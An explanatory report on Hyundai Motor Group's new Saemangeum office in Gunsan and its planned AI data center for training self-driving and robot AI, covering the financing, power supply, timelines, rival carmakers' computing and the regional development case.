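# Hyundai's Saemangeum office and AI data center project

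## What opened in Gunsan on 30 October 2026, and the plan behind it

Hyundai Motor Group (HMG), the South Korean business group that includes the carmakers Hyundai Motor and Kia, opened the HMG Saemangeum Office on 30 October 2026. The office is in Gunsan, a port city in Jeonbuk (North Jeolla) province on the country's west coast. It is meant to speed up the group's plan for an AI data center at Saemangeum, a large area that the state has been reclaiming from the sea. Hyundai wants to use the center's computers to train the AI that will drive its cars and control its robots. When the office opened, construction of the data center had not started, and the two companies that are to build and equip it did not yet exist.

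About 30 people attended the ceremony in the Future Mobility Tech Center of an automotive research institute, according to ZDNet Korea reporter 김 (2026) in *현대차그룹, 새만금 AI 데이터센터 사업 본격화…2027년 착공*. Shin Seung-kyu, the vice president in charge of Hyundai's project office for robotics and hydrogen, represented the group. Shin unveiled the signboard with three officials: Moon Seong-yo, head of the Saemangeum Development and Investment Agency, which administers the reclaimed area; Lee Won-taek, governor of Jeonbuk; and Kim Jae-jun, mayor of Gunsan. Shin called the office a symbol of the group's will to push the project through without wavering.

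The office's work is administrative. Its resident staff will help obtain permits for the site, prepare for the start of construction, deal with problems as they come up and keep in touch with the ministries concerned, according to *현대차그룹, 새만금 AI 데이터센터 내년 착공…9조원 투자 속도* (송, 2026, iNews24). Gunsan city said the staff will also negotiate with local authorities over living conditions for the people who are to settle there, according to *현대차그룹, 새만금사무소 개소…9조 대형 프로젝트 본궤도* (임, 2026, iNews24). The mayor promised quick permits in return. None of these reports includes the number of staff.

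### Five investors, and two companies still to come

The day's more substantial news was Hyundai's announcement that five of its affiliates had finally decided to invest in the data center. 함 (2026), reporting for the news site Insight in *현대차그룹, 새만금 AI 데이터센터 SPC 2곳 11월 설립... 내년 3월 착공*, lists them as Hyundai Motor, Kia, the parts maker Hyundai Mobis, the builder Hyundai Engineering & Construction and the IT services company Hyundai AutoEver. Until then, the project had rested on the whole group's statement of intent. Deciding to invest is still some way from paying in the money, and the only board vote that 함, 김 and 송 mention is Hyundai AutoEver's.

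The affiliates will invest through special purpose companies (SPCs). Investors set up an SPC for one project, and it has its own shareholders and debts. If the project fails, lenders can in principle claim only against that company, unless its owners have given guarantees. Hyundai plans two SPCs for the data center. One will put up the building and its infrastructure. The other will buy the chips and rent out computing time on them, which Hyundai calls a GPU service. Hyundai says it is separating the two because construction and computing require different expertise and each will move faster alone.

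Accounts of the opening differ on whether these companies already existed. Byun (2026), in *Hyundai accelerates AI data center push with new Saemangeum office*, wrote in The Korea Herald that the office "houses two special purpose companies", which implies that they did. But 김, 송 and 함, reporting the same announcement in Korean, all wrote that Hyundai planned to found both companies in November. 송 added that detailed design and the main permits would follow only after that, and quoted a Hyundai official who described the founding of the SPCs, which was still to come, as a signal that the investment was now properly under way. The Korean version is more reliable, and "houses" looks like a loose rendering of the office's role in a project that the two companies will carry out.

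Hyundai had set up one SPC in September, for a 200-megawatt solar power plant. That month it also began the architectural review that a large building needs before it can get a permit. When the office opened on 30 October, Hyundai had decided which affiliates would invest. It still planned to set up the data center companies, complete the detailed design, obtain the permits and build the data center.

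### Land from the sea

Saemangeum is an area of land reclaimed from the sea behind a wall about 34 kilometers long. The government began the reclamation in 1991, mainly to gain farmland, and finished the wall in 2010. It has since shifted its plans for the land towards industry and energy, most recently in a 2026 revision of the Saemangeum Master Plan, which governs land use there. The trade outlet Just Auto puts the reclaimed area at around 409 square kilometers.

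Hyundai's project would take up about 0.3 percent of this area, on a site of 1.124 million square meters, or a little over one square kilometer. When it announced the plan in February, Hyundai Motor Group (2026) said it chose Saemangeum for its abundant renewable energy and its connections by rail, port and airport.

The announced site area appears too small for all five parts of the plan, although Korean reports commonly present it as including them all, even the solar panels. A solar farm usually needs about a hectare per megawatt, so the 200-megawatt plant alone would cover two square kilometers, nearly twice the announced area. Either most of the panels will go elsewhere in Saemangeum or the site figure leaves them out.

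### Physical AI, and why people count data centers in megawatts

Hyundai wants to develop what it calls physical AI. The iNews24 article *현대차, AI 직접 만든다⋯새만금 500MW 데이터센터에 엔비디아 GPU 확보* (설, 2026) defines this as AI that perceives and judges the real world and directly moves a physical device such as a car or a robot. Such a system takes in camera images and other sensor readings and produces movements, such as turning a steering wheel or gripping with a hand, whereas a chatbot takes in and produces text. Developers train physical AI on very large stores of recorded driving and simulated accidents, or by having robots practise in a virtual copy of a factory. Hyundai intends to do this work at Saemangeum.

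The training runs on graphics processing units, or GPUs. These chips were first made to draw images on a screen, which requires many simple calculations at the same time. Training an AI model requires the same kind of work, so most large models are now trained and run on GPUs. Hyundai said in its February statement that it plans to install up to 50,000 GPUs at Saemangeum, in phases.

People in the industry nevertheless give the size of a data center in megawatts more often than in chips or floor space. A megawatt is a million watts, and a site's megawatt figure is the most electricity it can draw at any one moment. Owners replace the chips every few years, and each generation does more work than the last, so a count of chips goes out of date quickly. The power supply changes more slowly, and it limits how many chips can run at once. It also determines how much cooling the building needs,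 and a new high-voltage connection can take longer to get than the building takes to construct.

Jin Eun-sook, who heads information technology at Hyundai Motor and Kia, said on 12 August that the group had already chosen a 500-megawatt site, where the data center would be built by 2030. That is much more power than 50,000 GPUs seem to require. A current AI chip draws about two kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 50,000 would need roughly 100 megawatts. Jin was describing the site, which can leave room for later growth, so 500 megawatts is not necessarily the capacity planned for the 50,000-GPU data center.

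At 500 megawatts, Hyundai's data center would be large for Korea but not exceptional. On 28 November President Lee Jae Myung attended the groundbreaking for a GS Group campus at Donghae, on the east coast. The campus is to reach 2,400 megawatts in two equal phases, according to The Korea Times' *Lee vows all-out efforts to lead AI race at data center groundbreaking* (2026). A week earlier Lee had visited Ulsan, in the southeast, where the SK Group already has a data center under construction. Hyundai is thus neither the biggest nor the first of the Korean groups to build for AI. Its plan differs in that Hyundai would also own the factories and power plants around the data center.

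### The memorandum of 27 February

Hyundai, the national government and Jeonbuk province set out that larger plan in a memorandum of understanding (MOU) on 27 February 2026. An MOU is a signed statement of what the parties intend to do. Courts do not usually enforce it as a contract, so a company that withdraws generally owes nothing. The ceremony still carried political weight. President Lee, four ministers and Hyundai's executive chair, Euisun Chung, attended. So did the province's governor and the head of the Saemangeum agency, though other people held both posts by October.

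Hyundai's name for the whole plan is the Saemangeum AI Valley. The February statement divides the budget into five parts.

| Part | Budget (trillion won) | Planned size |
|---|---|---|
| AI data center | 5.8 | Up to 50,000 GPUs, in phases |
| Solar power | 1.3 | Gigawatt scale by 2035 |
| Hydrogen plant | 1.0 | 200 megawatts |
| Robot cluster | 0.4 | About 30,000 robots a year |
| Smart city | 0.4 | Not stated |
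| Total | 8.9 | |

Hyundai and the Korean press round the total to "about 9 trillion won". The data center accounts for nearly two thirds of it, and Shin said at the opening that its construction would start first. Saemangeum makes up about 7 percent of the 125.2 trillion won that Hyundai has announced it will invest in Korea between 2026 and 2030.

To supply power, Hyundai wants to expand from a 99-megawatt solar facility, in which it has had a part since 2021, to a gigawatt. It describes the result as "reliable, predictable baseload power", which is generous because solar panels produce nothing at night. The solar plant is also meant to help the group keep its RE100 pledge to use only renewable electricity, which would be harder if the data center ran on ordinary grid power.

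The hydrogen plant would use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen in a machine called an electrolyzer. Hyundai plans to sell or use the hydrogen as fuel for trams and buses, and to build filling stations for it. The group also has a factory under construction in Ulsan that will make electrolyzers, and it hopes to install a gigawatt of them across Korea, so the Saemangeum plant would also demonstrate its equipment. At full output, a 200-megawatt electrolyzer uses as much power as the solar company founded in September could deliver at noon on a clear day. The plant would therefore compete with the data center for power unless someone stored the hydrogen and turned it back into electricity after dark, which would lose a considerable amount of energy.

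The robot cluster would make Hyundai's own robots and, as a "foundry", robots that other firms design but do not want to manufacture themselves. A zone for component suppliers would sit beside it, which Hyundai presents as a way for makers of car parts to move into robot parts. The data center would train the robots' software, the factory would build their bodies, and robots in use would send back data for the next round of training. The data center and factory do not need to be close together for this, because the data can be sent over long distances, but at Saemangeum they would share land, power and the attention of the same officials.

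The smart city is the vaguest of the five. Hyundai describes a district that runs on locally made hydrogen and uses physical AI in transport, logistics and public safety, and it hopes to sell the model abroad later. The district would be a customer for the data center's computing and would supply it with data from real streets. Hyundai's statement gives no population or area, and 0.4 trillion won is too little to build much of a city, so the plan is more plausibly for a demonstration district.

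Hyundai also forecast that the plan would bring 16 trillion won in total economic effect and about 71,000 jobs. The jobs figure covers "direct, indirect and induced employment" throughout Korea, so it includes workers at suppliers and at the restaurants and other businesses where employees spend their wages. It is not an estimate of how many people will work at Saemangeum, and a data center needs few workers once it is built.

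### Support, and three open questions

The project has gained support from public lenders, Nvidia and the national government since February. On 6 April Hyundai signed a second memorandum, on financial support, with the state-owned Korea Development Bank and other public lenders, according to The Financial News' *Hyundai Motor Group to Accelerate Building a ‘Saemangeum Hub’* (2026). In June Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the American chip designer Nvidia, agreed to cooperate on the project, according to 양 (2026), in *엔비디아 품은 현대차 '새만금 AI'···'피지컬 AI' 거점 기대*. President Lee has made regional projects of this type a national policy. According to The Korea Times' *Lee visits AI data center construction site in Ulsan* (2026), the government wants three hubs, including one in Honam, the southwestern region that includes Jeonbuk, and Lee describes AI data centers as both customers for Korea's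 chipmakers and infrastructure for robots and self-driving cars.

The governing Democratic Party showed its support on 29 October, the day before the opening, when its leader, Kim Min-seok, attended a meeting in Saemangeum organized by a party committee. Hyundai's vice chair, Chang Jae-hoon, reported there that the work was going to plan. *현대차그룹, 9조원 투자 '새만금 AI 밸리' 구축 속도* (최, 2026) reports that Chang also asked for the interest and support of the government and the National Assembly, saying this would lead more companies to invest in Saemangeum. By then Hyundai was also part of a government-led task force, where it discussed permits and infrastructure.

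The reports on the opening by 김, 송, 함 and 임 draw on announcements from Hyundai and Gunsan city, and none quotes a critic. Everyone who spoke at the ceremony had a stake in the project's success. The plan's own numbers give grounds for doubt on three questions.

The first question is who will pay, and for which chips. On 30 October Hyundai was still working out the financing with the Korea Development Bank and discussing technical cooperation with foreign companies. Its budget also looks small next to GS's at Donghae. GS expects to spend up to 120 trillion won on 2.4 gigawatts, or about 50 trillion won per gigawatt, while Hyundai's 5.8 trillion won for a 500-megawatt site is less than 12 trillion won per gigawatt. The gap is large enough to need explaining, though the comparison is rough because one total may include chips that the other leaves out, and Hyundai may not fill its site at once.

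Electricity is the second issue. Supporters say sunlight is the best reason to build at Saemangeum. A sceptic would compare the first solar plant, which has a capacity of 200 megawatts and works only by day, with the 500 megawatts the site may eventually draw around the clock and the 200 megawatts for the electrolyzer.

The third is time. Hyundai intends to break ground in March 2027 and open the data center for regular service in early 2030. In February it had talked of completing the center by 2029. The two dates are compatible if installing and testing the machines takes some months after construction ends, but they leave little room for a delayed permit or power line.

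## Hyundai's case: why a carmaker wants its own AI data center

Hyundai could avoid these problems by renting computers from a cloud provider or licensing driving software, and it has already agreed to use Nvidia's software in some of its cars. The group's argument for its own data center starts from a distinction Jin Eun-sook drew at the event in Seoul on 12 August 2026.

Jin used "upstream" for the AI that goes into Hyundai's products, such as self-driving systems and robots, and "downstream" for AI that helps employees with personnel work, planning and documents. 설 reported that Hyundai develops upstream AI itself, including the foundation models, which are large general models that engineers adapt to particular tasks. For downstream work, it uses other companies' existing technology. Customers notice how a car drives, so spending on driving AI can win sales, unlike spending on office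 AI.

Park Min-woo makes the same case more urgently. Park worked at Tesla and Nvidia and now heads the Advanced Vehicle Platform (AVP) Division, which develops vehicle software for Hyundai and Kia, and 42dot, the group's self-driving software subsidiary. At a press event on 11 September, Park said carmakers would soon find it hard to sell cars without self-driving functions, according to *"자율주행없는 車 안팔린다"…현대차, 엔비디아 협업·아트리아AI 개발로 '투트랙'* (최, 2026). Hyundai will launch with Nvidia's system, but Park does not want the company's future to depend on Nvidia.

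Euisun Chung, the executive chair, gave the broadest version of Hyundai's case on 24 July at an AI summit in San Francisco. According to Hyundai Motor Group (2026), Chung described the carmaker becoming a "Physical AI solution company". It would start with intelligent cars and robots, move on to factories where AI coordinates production and logistics, and eventually connect whole cities. Chung thinks a carmaker can do this because its machines can send back data as they work, which is then used in the next round of training. Hyundai calls this loop a data flywheel and wants cars and factories to supply data as well as robots. AI companies can collect text and pictures from the internet, but few run car plants or sell millions of cars that could supply this kind of data.

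Chung also named the partners Hyundai relies on for upstream AI. Nvidia supplies chips and driving software. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, works on humanoid robots with Boston Dynamics, the American robot maker that Hyundai controls. Hyundai's main role with Waymo, Google's sister company for robotaxis, is to build suitable cars. Jin's rule therefore describes Hyundai's long-term aims better than its current practice.

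### One network from camera to steering wheel

Hyundai has explained self-driving more fully than its other uses for the computing. Older self-driving systems divide the task among separate programs. One finds lanes, vehicles and pedestrians in the sensor data, another predicts where the vehicles and pedestrians will move, and a third chooses a path using rules that engineers wrote. An end-to-end system replaces these programs with a single neural network that turns sensor readings into driving actions. The network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Hyundai's end-to-end system is Atria AI, which the AVP Division and 42dot are developing together.

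Training usually begins with recordings of people driving. For each moment in a recording, the network calculates an action, and a program measures how much it differs from the driver's. The program then changes the network's values slightly to reduce the total error over all the recordings. The amount of calculation grows roughly with the size of the network multiplied by the amount of data. Several cameras filming for thousands of hours produce a lot of data, and engineers repeat the training each time they change the design.

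A network trained in this way does best in situations that appear often in the recordings, and dangerous situations are rare in them. 42dot's Jeong Seong-gyun said that about half of the data the company collects consists of similar scenes, such as driving at a steady speed in a straight lane (김, 2026, *카메라 8개로 서울 도심 뚫었다…"자율주행 데이터, 5년 내 경쟁사 추월"*). More recordings of such scenes would add little. Under the plan 송 described on 30 October, the Saemangeum center would therefore train and check the driving network around the clock on both road recordings and artificial scenes of severe weather and sudden obstacles.

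Hyundai says it needs this material for Level 4 driving. At Level 2, a car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. Hyundai uses "Level 2+" for cars that let drivers take their hands off the wheel on highways and "Level 2++" for cars that also allow it on city streets (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor Group targets hands-free urban driving by 2029*). At Level 4, a car needs no driver within a defined area, so an empty robotaxi that misreads an obstacle has no human to correct it, unlike a Level 2 car.

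### An obstacle in heavy rain

42dot's test cars carry a Special Event Recorder. When something unexpected happens, it saves the data from the 15 seconds before and after the event and sends them to a server over the mobile network, according to 최 (2026), in *사람 눈 대신 카메라가 본다…현대차 SDV 테스트카의 자율주행은*. Such an event could be a self-driving test car braking late, in heavy rain, for a crate that has fallen from a truck on the highway.

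Engineers then study what the software got wrong. They might find that spray hid the crate from the cameras, or that the network mistook it for a reflection on the wet road. The cause determines what other examples they need. 42dot also has software that searches its recordings for scenes that the network misreads or has difficulty processing and moves them to the front of the training queue, a technique called hard example mining.

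Thirty seconds of video is too little to train on, because the network might learn only to brake at that spot on that highway. 42dot can turn a recording into a three-dimensional scene with a method called Gaussian splatting, which represents the road and everything on it as a very large number of soft colored blobs. Software adjusts the blobs until they reproduce the original pictures, and can then draw the scene from positions where no camera stood. Engineers could move the crate to another lane, make the rain heavier or put a motorcycle beside the car. They could turn one late braking into thousands of different cases, and the simulated car could crash in many of them without hurting anyone.

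The engineers would add some of these cases to the training data and keep others back for testing. They would also have to include plenty of ordinary wet roads, because if every rainy scene in the training data had a crate in it, the network might start braking for puddles. After retraining, they would test the new version on the held-back crate cases, and on older problems to check that it had not become worse at something else.

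If it passes, 42dot installs it in a test car. Workshop staff first run a "smoke test" to check that the driving functions start and communicate properly with the car's other controls. The car then returns to the road where the trouble began. In a finished product, the last step would be a wireless update to customers' cars, but no customer has a car that runs Atria.

Rebuilding the scene, simulating the variants, retraining and testing all use GPUs, and Hyundai wants to do this work at Saemangeum. More chips would let Hyundai simulate more variants and shorten the wait between versions. It would still need cars on the road to find the crate, and engineers to work out why the car braked late.

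### Robots in a simulated factory, and virtual crash tests

Robots need simulation even more than cars do. A carmaker can use cameras to record the good driving that people do every day, but nobody has a comparable set of recordings showing humanoid robots handling car parts.

Hyundai wants to train vision-language-action (VLA) models for robots. A worker might tell a robot to put a door seal on the second shelf. The model takes in the words and the view from the robot's cameras, identifies the seal and the shelf, and produces the arm and hand movements. An older industrial robot repeats movements programmed for one part in one position, so it fails if the seal lies the wrong way round.

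Hyundai plans to train these models in a digital twin, a simulated copy of a workplace that includes the parts' weight and how they slide and collide. Many copies of a robot can practise there at once. The training program rewards movements that put the seal on the shelf, and dropping a part does no damage. 송 also lists finer control of robot joints and service robots for places less orderly than a factory. The method's main weakness is that simulators do not reproduce friction, soft materials and contact exactly. A grip that works in the digital twin can fail on real rubber, so developers still have to test and correct the model on physical robots.

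42dot is developing a VLA model for cars too. Atria goes directly from sensor input to driving action, while the new model first reasons in words. Hyundai hopes this will help in complicated traffic and make it easier to explain why a car acted as it did. 42dot was testing the model in simulation in September and planned to start testing it in real cars at the end of 2026 or in early 2027.

It is unclear how much robot training would move to Saemangeum. Google DeepMind can use Google's computers, and neither Chung's speech nor the October announcement explained how the partners would divide the work. If Google trains the main models for Boston Dynamics' robots on its own machines, Saemangeum may be used for little more than adapting those models to Hyundai's factories.

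Vehicle engineering is the third use Hyundai gives, and the least dependent on a new data center. To simulate a crash, engineers divide a digital car into millions of small pieces and calculate how each one bends. To simulate airflow, they do much the same with the air around the body. Carmakers ran both kinds of simulation long before the current AI boom. AI can speed up the work by learning from old simulations to estimate the result for a new shape. Engineers then need to run the full calculation only for the best designs. Hyundai also wants to use AI in early styling and in managing battery heat, and says the aim is to relieve researchers of repetitive work.

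This use does not fit neatly into Jin's scheme, because safer car bodies and lower drag are part of the product, but the software is a tool for employees. Hyundai Motor Group (2026) presented a "Crash Safety AI Assistant" at the August event alongside H Chat Pro, its office chatbot.

### Where the driving and robot programs stood in December 2026

On 2 December, Motional, the Hyundai group's American self-driving company, began a paid robotaxi service in Las Vegas with no one at the wheel. The same day, Hyundai's own self-driving technology failed a state test in South Korea.

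Nam (2026) reports in *Hyundai Motor's Motional begins commercial service of robotaxi in Las Vegas* that passengers in Las Vegas can get Motional's electric Hyundai Ioniq 5 cars through Uber for the price of a normal ride. The Level 4 cars serve the Strip, downtown and other busy areas. Motional had run a pilot in the city since 2022 and had repeatedly postponed the commercial launch since 2024. It started with only "a handful of vehicles" (Dnistran, *Hyundai's Robotaxi Service Is Now Fully Driverless*) and planned to add more by the end of the year. The launch is a technical achievement, but a small fleet in a city Motional already knows is little evidence of whether the business will be profitable.

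The Korean test took place in Gwangju, in the southwest. Hyundai and the transport ministry had planned to start a Level 4 pilot of technology based on Atria there by the end of the year. The Korea Automobile Testing & Research Institute failed the technology, and Hyundai had to postpone the demonstrations, according to Lee (2026), in *Hyundai's 2-track self-driving bid risks losing control of software future*. Lee does not report why it failed or by how much. The setback contrasts with videos that 42dot had shown journalists in September, in which an Atria car drove through Seoul's rush hour and in rain with no visible intervention by the driver. 최 pointed out at the time that the company had chosen the videos and did not let the journalists ride in the car.

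| Program | Latest reported status | Next target |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia-based Level 2+ | In development | On sale in first half of 2028 |
| Nvidia-based Level 2++ | In development | On sale in second half of 2028 |
| Atria AI, Level 2++ | In test cars | On sale in second half of 2029 |
| Level 4 pilot in Gwangju | Failed state test, 2 December | New date not stated |
| Motional robotaxi | Paid driverless rides since 2 December | Larger fleet by end of 2026 |
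| Atlas humanoid robot | Awaiting deployment in Hyundai's factories | US plant for up to 30,000 robots a year by 2028 |

Hyundai's announcements about Atlas, Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot, are mostly plans. Hyundai intends to use the robot first in the group's own factories, including its plant in Georgia, and to expand its use as it passes further checks. In July Hyundai described a plant that could make up to 30,000 robots a year by 2028, while in April The Asia Business Daily's *Euisun Chung* put Atlas production at 30,000 a year by 2030. The two dates would be consistent if the plant takes about two years to reach full output.

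Hyundai has also been hiring. In July it announced a new unit, AVP Silicon Valley, led by Jeremy Ma, who had worked on self-driving, robotics and computer vision at NASA, Apple and Nvidia, according to *'車·로봇 넘어 도시도 AI 지능화' ..현대차그룹, 실리콘밸리서 비전 구체화* (김, 2026).

### Owning, renting or licensing

Jin argues that Hyundai should develop its own driving and robot models. Hyundai could do this without owning the computers, because a company can write its own software, keep its own data and train its own models on rented GPUs, as many AI companies do. Jin's argument alone therefore doesn't justify building the Saemangeum data center.

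Hyundai may want its own data center to keep control of its data. Recordings from cars can include faces, number plates and people's routes, and a digital twin of a factory can reveal how Hyundai makes its products. On its own site, Hyundai would not have to trust a cloud provider with this data. But Jin said in August that when the group uses outside AI, it already protects its information through contracts and by logging what employees do. Hyundai would need to explain why similar measures could not protect driving data. Some of the center's data may also leave the site anyway, because the technical cooperation Hyundai was discussing in October would partly be for connecting the center to large cloud services.

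Assured capacity is a better reason to own a data center. A developer that rents GPUs by the hour may find none available or face a higher price when it needs thousands at once. A carmaker that has promised regulators a safety fix cannot wait long for computers. But cloud providers also sell reserved capacity for several years at a time, which gives much the same assurance without building anything. Owning becomes more attractive if Hyundai expects to need tens of thousands of GPUs for a decade or more.

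Whether owning saves money depends largely on utilization, the share of time the chips are busy. Suppose, for illustration, that a GPU costs its owner 60 won an hour, whether or not it is used, and that a cloud provider charges 100 won for an hour of use. If Hyundai keeps the chip busy 80 percent of the time, each useful hour costs 75 won and owning is cheaper. At 50 percent, each useful hour costs 120 won and renting is cheaper. The break-even point in this example is 60 percent.

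Hyundai's own demand will probably be uneven. Engineers may use the whole data center for a big training run and then spend weeks studying the results. The company that is to own the GPUs could sell the idle hours to outside customers. But those customers would want guarantees too, and Hyundai's engineers could not count on the GPUs promised to them in a busy week. Hyundai Motor and Kia would presumably still rent their computing time, but from this company, which belongs to the group.

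Timing is an argument against building the center. It is due to open in early 2030, but Hyundai wants to sell cars with Atria in the second half of 2029, so engineers will have to train the first version somewhere else. At the opening of an electric car plant in Ulsan in early December, Chung said that self-driving cars would be much more common in two to two and a half years, which means by about the middle of 2029, and that various institutions would then be judging how capable and safe they were. To compete by then, Hyundai will have to rent computers or use existing ones, and Saemangeum can help only with later versions.

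Licensing Nvidia's software would be faster, since it is due in Hyundai's cars more than a year before Atria. In March Hyundai and Kia widened their partnership with Nvidia to cover driver assistance in some production cars and, eventually, robotaxis with Motional, according to Hyundai Motor Group's *Hyundai Motor, Kia and NVIDIA Expand Strategic Partnership for Next-Generation Autonomous Driving*. Relying on Nvidia permanently would save a carmaker much of the development cost. But Nvidia can sell the same system to Hyundai's competitors, and a carmaker with no system of its own is in a weak position when the price goes up. These are good reasons to keep working on Atria even if Nvidia's system is better at first.

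Hyundai is trying to get both benefits. It will use the data from its work with Nvidia to develop Atria, 최 reported. It is also fitting cars from Hyundai, Kia, 42dot and Motional with a standard set of sensors from Nvidia's Hyperion 10 design, so that engineers can combine the recordings. This makes the data more useful but ties Hyundai's own system to Nvidia's design. Lee quotes an auto industry official who called it pragmatic to use Nvidia as a bridge, but warned that foreign rivals could advance further in the meantime.

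### How much computing rivals have

Tesla has chosen to own much of its computing. In its shareholder update for the second quarter of 2025, it reported that the training cluster at its Texas factory was equivalent to 67,000 Nvidia H100s, the standard AI chip of the previous generation. By early 2026 it was building a second cluster, Cortex 2, on the same site.

XPeng, a much smaller Chinese carmaker, built substantial computing capacity with fewer resources. In April 2025 it reported a cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs that could perform ten billion billion calculations a second, about as many as 10,000 H100s, and said it kept the cluster more than 90 percent busy. XPeng set up its training center with the cloud business of Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, so it did not have to build everything alone.

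Hyundai's supply agreement with Nvidia covers 50,000 Blackwell chips, each of which does roughly twice the training work of an H100. Together they would equal about 100,000 H100s, or one and a half times Tesla's Texas cluster in mid-2025 and ten times XPeng's. But Hyundai's data center is planned for 2030, while the Tesla and XPeng machines were already running in 2025, and both companies have had time to expand. Hyundai also wants the chips for robots, factories and perhaps outside customers, so it cannot use all of them for self-driving.

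XPeng was already selling driver assistance for city streets with about a tenth of the computing Hyundai plans, which counts against the argument that a carmaker needs a giant data center of its own. Tesla's example is more favorable to Hyundai, since Tesla kept adding computers after it had a product and a large fleet. Neither example shows that Hyundai would be further ahead today if it had more GPUs.

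### Is computing what holds Hyundai back?

That would require Hyundai's engineers to be short of computers but have plenty of useful data and a working organization. The evidence from 2026 instead points to a shortage of data and organizational problems.

Hyundai is far behind its rivals in driving data. Lee put Tesla's total at about 7 billion miles (11 billion kilometers) of real driving by the end of 2025. Waymo had about 160 million kilometers and the Chinese company Baidu about 110 million by the middle of that year. Hyundai did not disclose its total. 42dot has about 40 cars that collect data, each for at least 80 hours a week. If they average 40 kilometers an hour, they cover between 6 and 7 million kilometers a year. They would need about 24 years to match Waymo's mid-2025 total and could not realistically match Tesla's. Distance is a crude measure, because a purpose-built car with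 a roof-mounted laser scanner records more per kilometer than a customer's car that uploads only short clips, but that difference would have to be very large to close the gap.

Hyundai hopes to catch up in driving data through its sales volume. Hyundai and Kia sell more than 7 million cars a year, and 42dot said in September that they could overtake rivals' accumulated data within five years once mass production of self-driving systems got going. This is arithmetically plausible, since a million suitably equipped cars, each driven 12,000 kilometers a year, would cover 12 billion kilometers in a year, more than Tesla's total at the end of 2025. But Tesla's total will keep growing, and Hyundai's first cars of this kind don't go on sale until 2028.

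At the Ulsan opening, Chung said that "there were bottlenecks when hardware and software engineers tried to collaborate" in the research center, and that a traditional carmaker had needed time to reconcile their ways of thinking. More GPUs would not have solved that problem. Lee also blames strict regulations and a shortage of road data for Korea's lag in self-driving, which he puts at about two years behind China.

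Park has not blamed a lack of computing power for Atria's late date either. Park told journalists in September that Hyundai could have produced Atria sooner with an all-out effort, but might then have ended up with a half-finished system. The worst failure Park remembered from Tesla and Nvidia was exhausting staff by rushing at the nearest goal. Hyundai has an obvious interest in presenting a late launch as a choice, and 황 (2026), in *'박민우 체제' 반년···현대차, 엔비디아로 먼저 달리고 '아트리아'로 승부 본다*, reported concern that 2029 was too late. Still, Hyundai had a data center to justify, so this would have been a natural time to mention a GPU shortage if it had one. Jin had said a month earlier that the group was getting as many GPUs as it needed through Nvidia.

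Computing is part of Hyundai's own account of what matters. Park said in September that success depends on how much data a company has, how fast it learns from them and how soon the results reach its products. More GPUs can speed up the learning. Kwon Jung-hyun, who runs the group's center for self-driving development, described the speed of the data flywheel as the product of scale, quality, efficiency and operations. Kwon did not list computing separately, though efficient simulation depends on it. Doubling any one of the four factors doubles the speed, but a factor close to zero nearly stops the flywheel. By this reasoning, a huge data center would do little for a company with 40 cars collecting data.

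Hyundai could need much more computing power by 2030. If its cars start sending back recordings in large numbers in 2028, its engineers will have far more data to sort, simulate and train on. The VLA models may also need more computation than Atria. Hyundai would then have a good use for a large data center, if it has sold the cars and its hardware and software engineers have learned to work together. In the reports on the August and September events, no executive said how many GPUs the group uses today or how long its engineers wait for them, so outsiders cannot tell how close it is to the limit of its current capacity.

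## The government's and the province's case, and the objections to it

Officials in Seoul and Jeonbuk support the data center mainly for what it could do for the region, so their case does not depend on whether Hyundai needs its own computers. Much of South Korea's well-paid work is in and around Seoul, and young people from the provinces move there for it. In Jeonbuk, 38 percent of young people have a job, compared with 45 percent nationally, according to a briefing by the Jeonbuk Institute, the province's research body, described in *새만금 청년유입, '고용·정주 통합'에 달렸다* (김양근, 2026).

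President Lee promised at the February signing to make Hyundai's investment a prime example of companies expanding outside the capital, according to Asia Economy's *Stock Surges and Record-Breaking Investment Unveiled* (2026). 함 (2026) reported in *현대차그룹 새만금 8.9조 투자에 정부 힘 싣는다... 교통망 확충·보조금 지원 추진* that budget minister Park Hong-keun visited the site on 28 October and spoke of a "leading success model of balanced national development".

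Supporters also want to put long-idle land to use. The state has spent 17 trillion won on Saemangeum, nearly twice what Hyundai plans to invest, and the reclamation is still unfinished. 김한식 (2026), in *새만금이 '확' 달라진다*, wrote that Saemangeum was about to lose its bad reputation as "sleeping land". Past spending doesn't by itself justify spending more, but the sea wall is already built, so a new tenant can bring wages and taxes without the state paying for the wall again.

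The most ambitious claim in the case is that Hyundai will attract other companies. Moon Seong-yo, the head of the Saemangeum agency, wants "second and third global companies" to follow. Governor Lee Won-taek also expects other firms to follow and good jobs to come, and Gunsan's mayor has promised quick permits. A large tenant can attract others because its suppliers may want to be close by, nearby companies can use the roads and power lines that the state builds for it, and its arrival may persuade other companies that the government is serious this time.

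However, Hyundai would not quite be the first large tenant. Battery companies had already moved in and sharply increased the demand for industrial land, according to *새만금 기본계획 변경…공공주도 매립으로 개발 '속도'* (김양근, 2026). A data center also gives suppliers little reason to move nearby, since its most expensive parts are chips that can be flown in from anywhere. The robot factory would give them a better reason, because it would need motors, sensors and metal parts every day.

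Some people in Jeonbuk think the province is getting too little, comparing Hyundai's plan with a semiconductor cluster for Gwangju, further south. 임형섭 (2026) reports in *李대통령 "현대車 새만금투자 엄청난 것"* that in July President Lee called Hyundai's investment "enormous" and the complaint irresponsible. The same month, 김 (2026) reported in *새만금 9조·영남권 42조…현대차, 서남-동남권 잇는 '첨단산업 지도' 그린다* that Hyundai had announced 42 trillion won for the southeast, almost five times its Saemangeum budget. The Saemangeum plan is still very large for a province with few big employers, but it would not make Jeonbuk the center of Hyundai's Korean business.

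### The new Master Plan

On 28 October the Saemangeum Committee, chaired by Prime Minister Han Seong-sook, approved the revised Saemangeum Master Plan. The revision moves the target for completing the development from 2050 to 2035 and expands the industrial area from 12.1 to 37.5 square kilometers across Gunsan and neighboring Gimje and Buan. 김양근 wrote in the second part of the series on the plan that Hyundai's investment prompted the revision because the old timetable was too slow for it. But the extra industrial land is more than 22 times the size of Hyundai's announced site, so most of it is for other companies.

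The plan also changes who pays for making land. Until now the state expected private developers to pay upfront to fill in the shallow water, and many stayed away because they did not know when they would recover their costs. Under the revised plan the Saemangeum Development Corporation, a public company, will issue bonds and do the work itself. This removes one cause of delay but moves the risk to the public, because the corporation will owe interest even if the land sells slowly. 김양근 notes that the 2035 date depends on the corporation issuing enough bonds on time.

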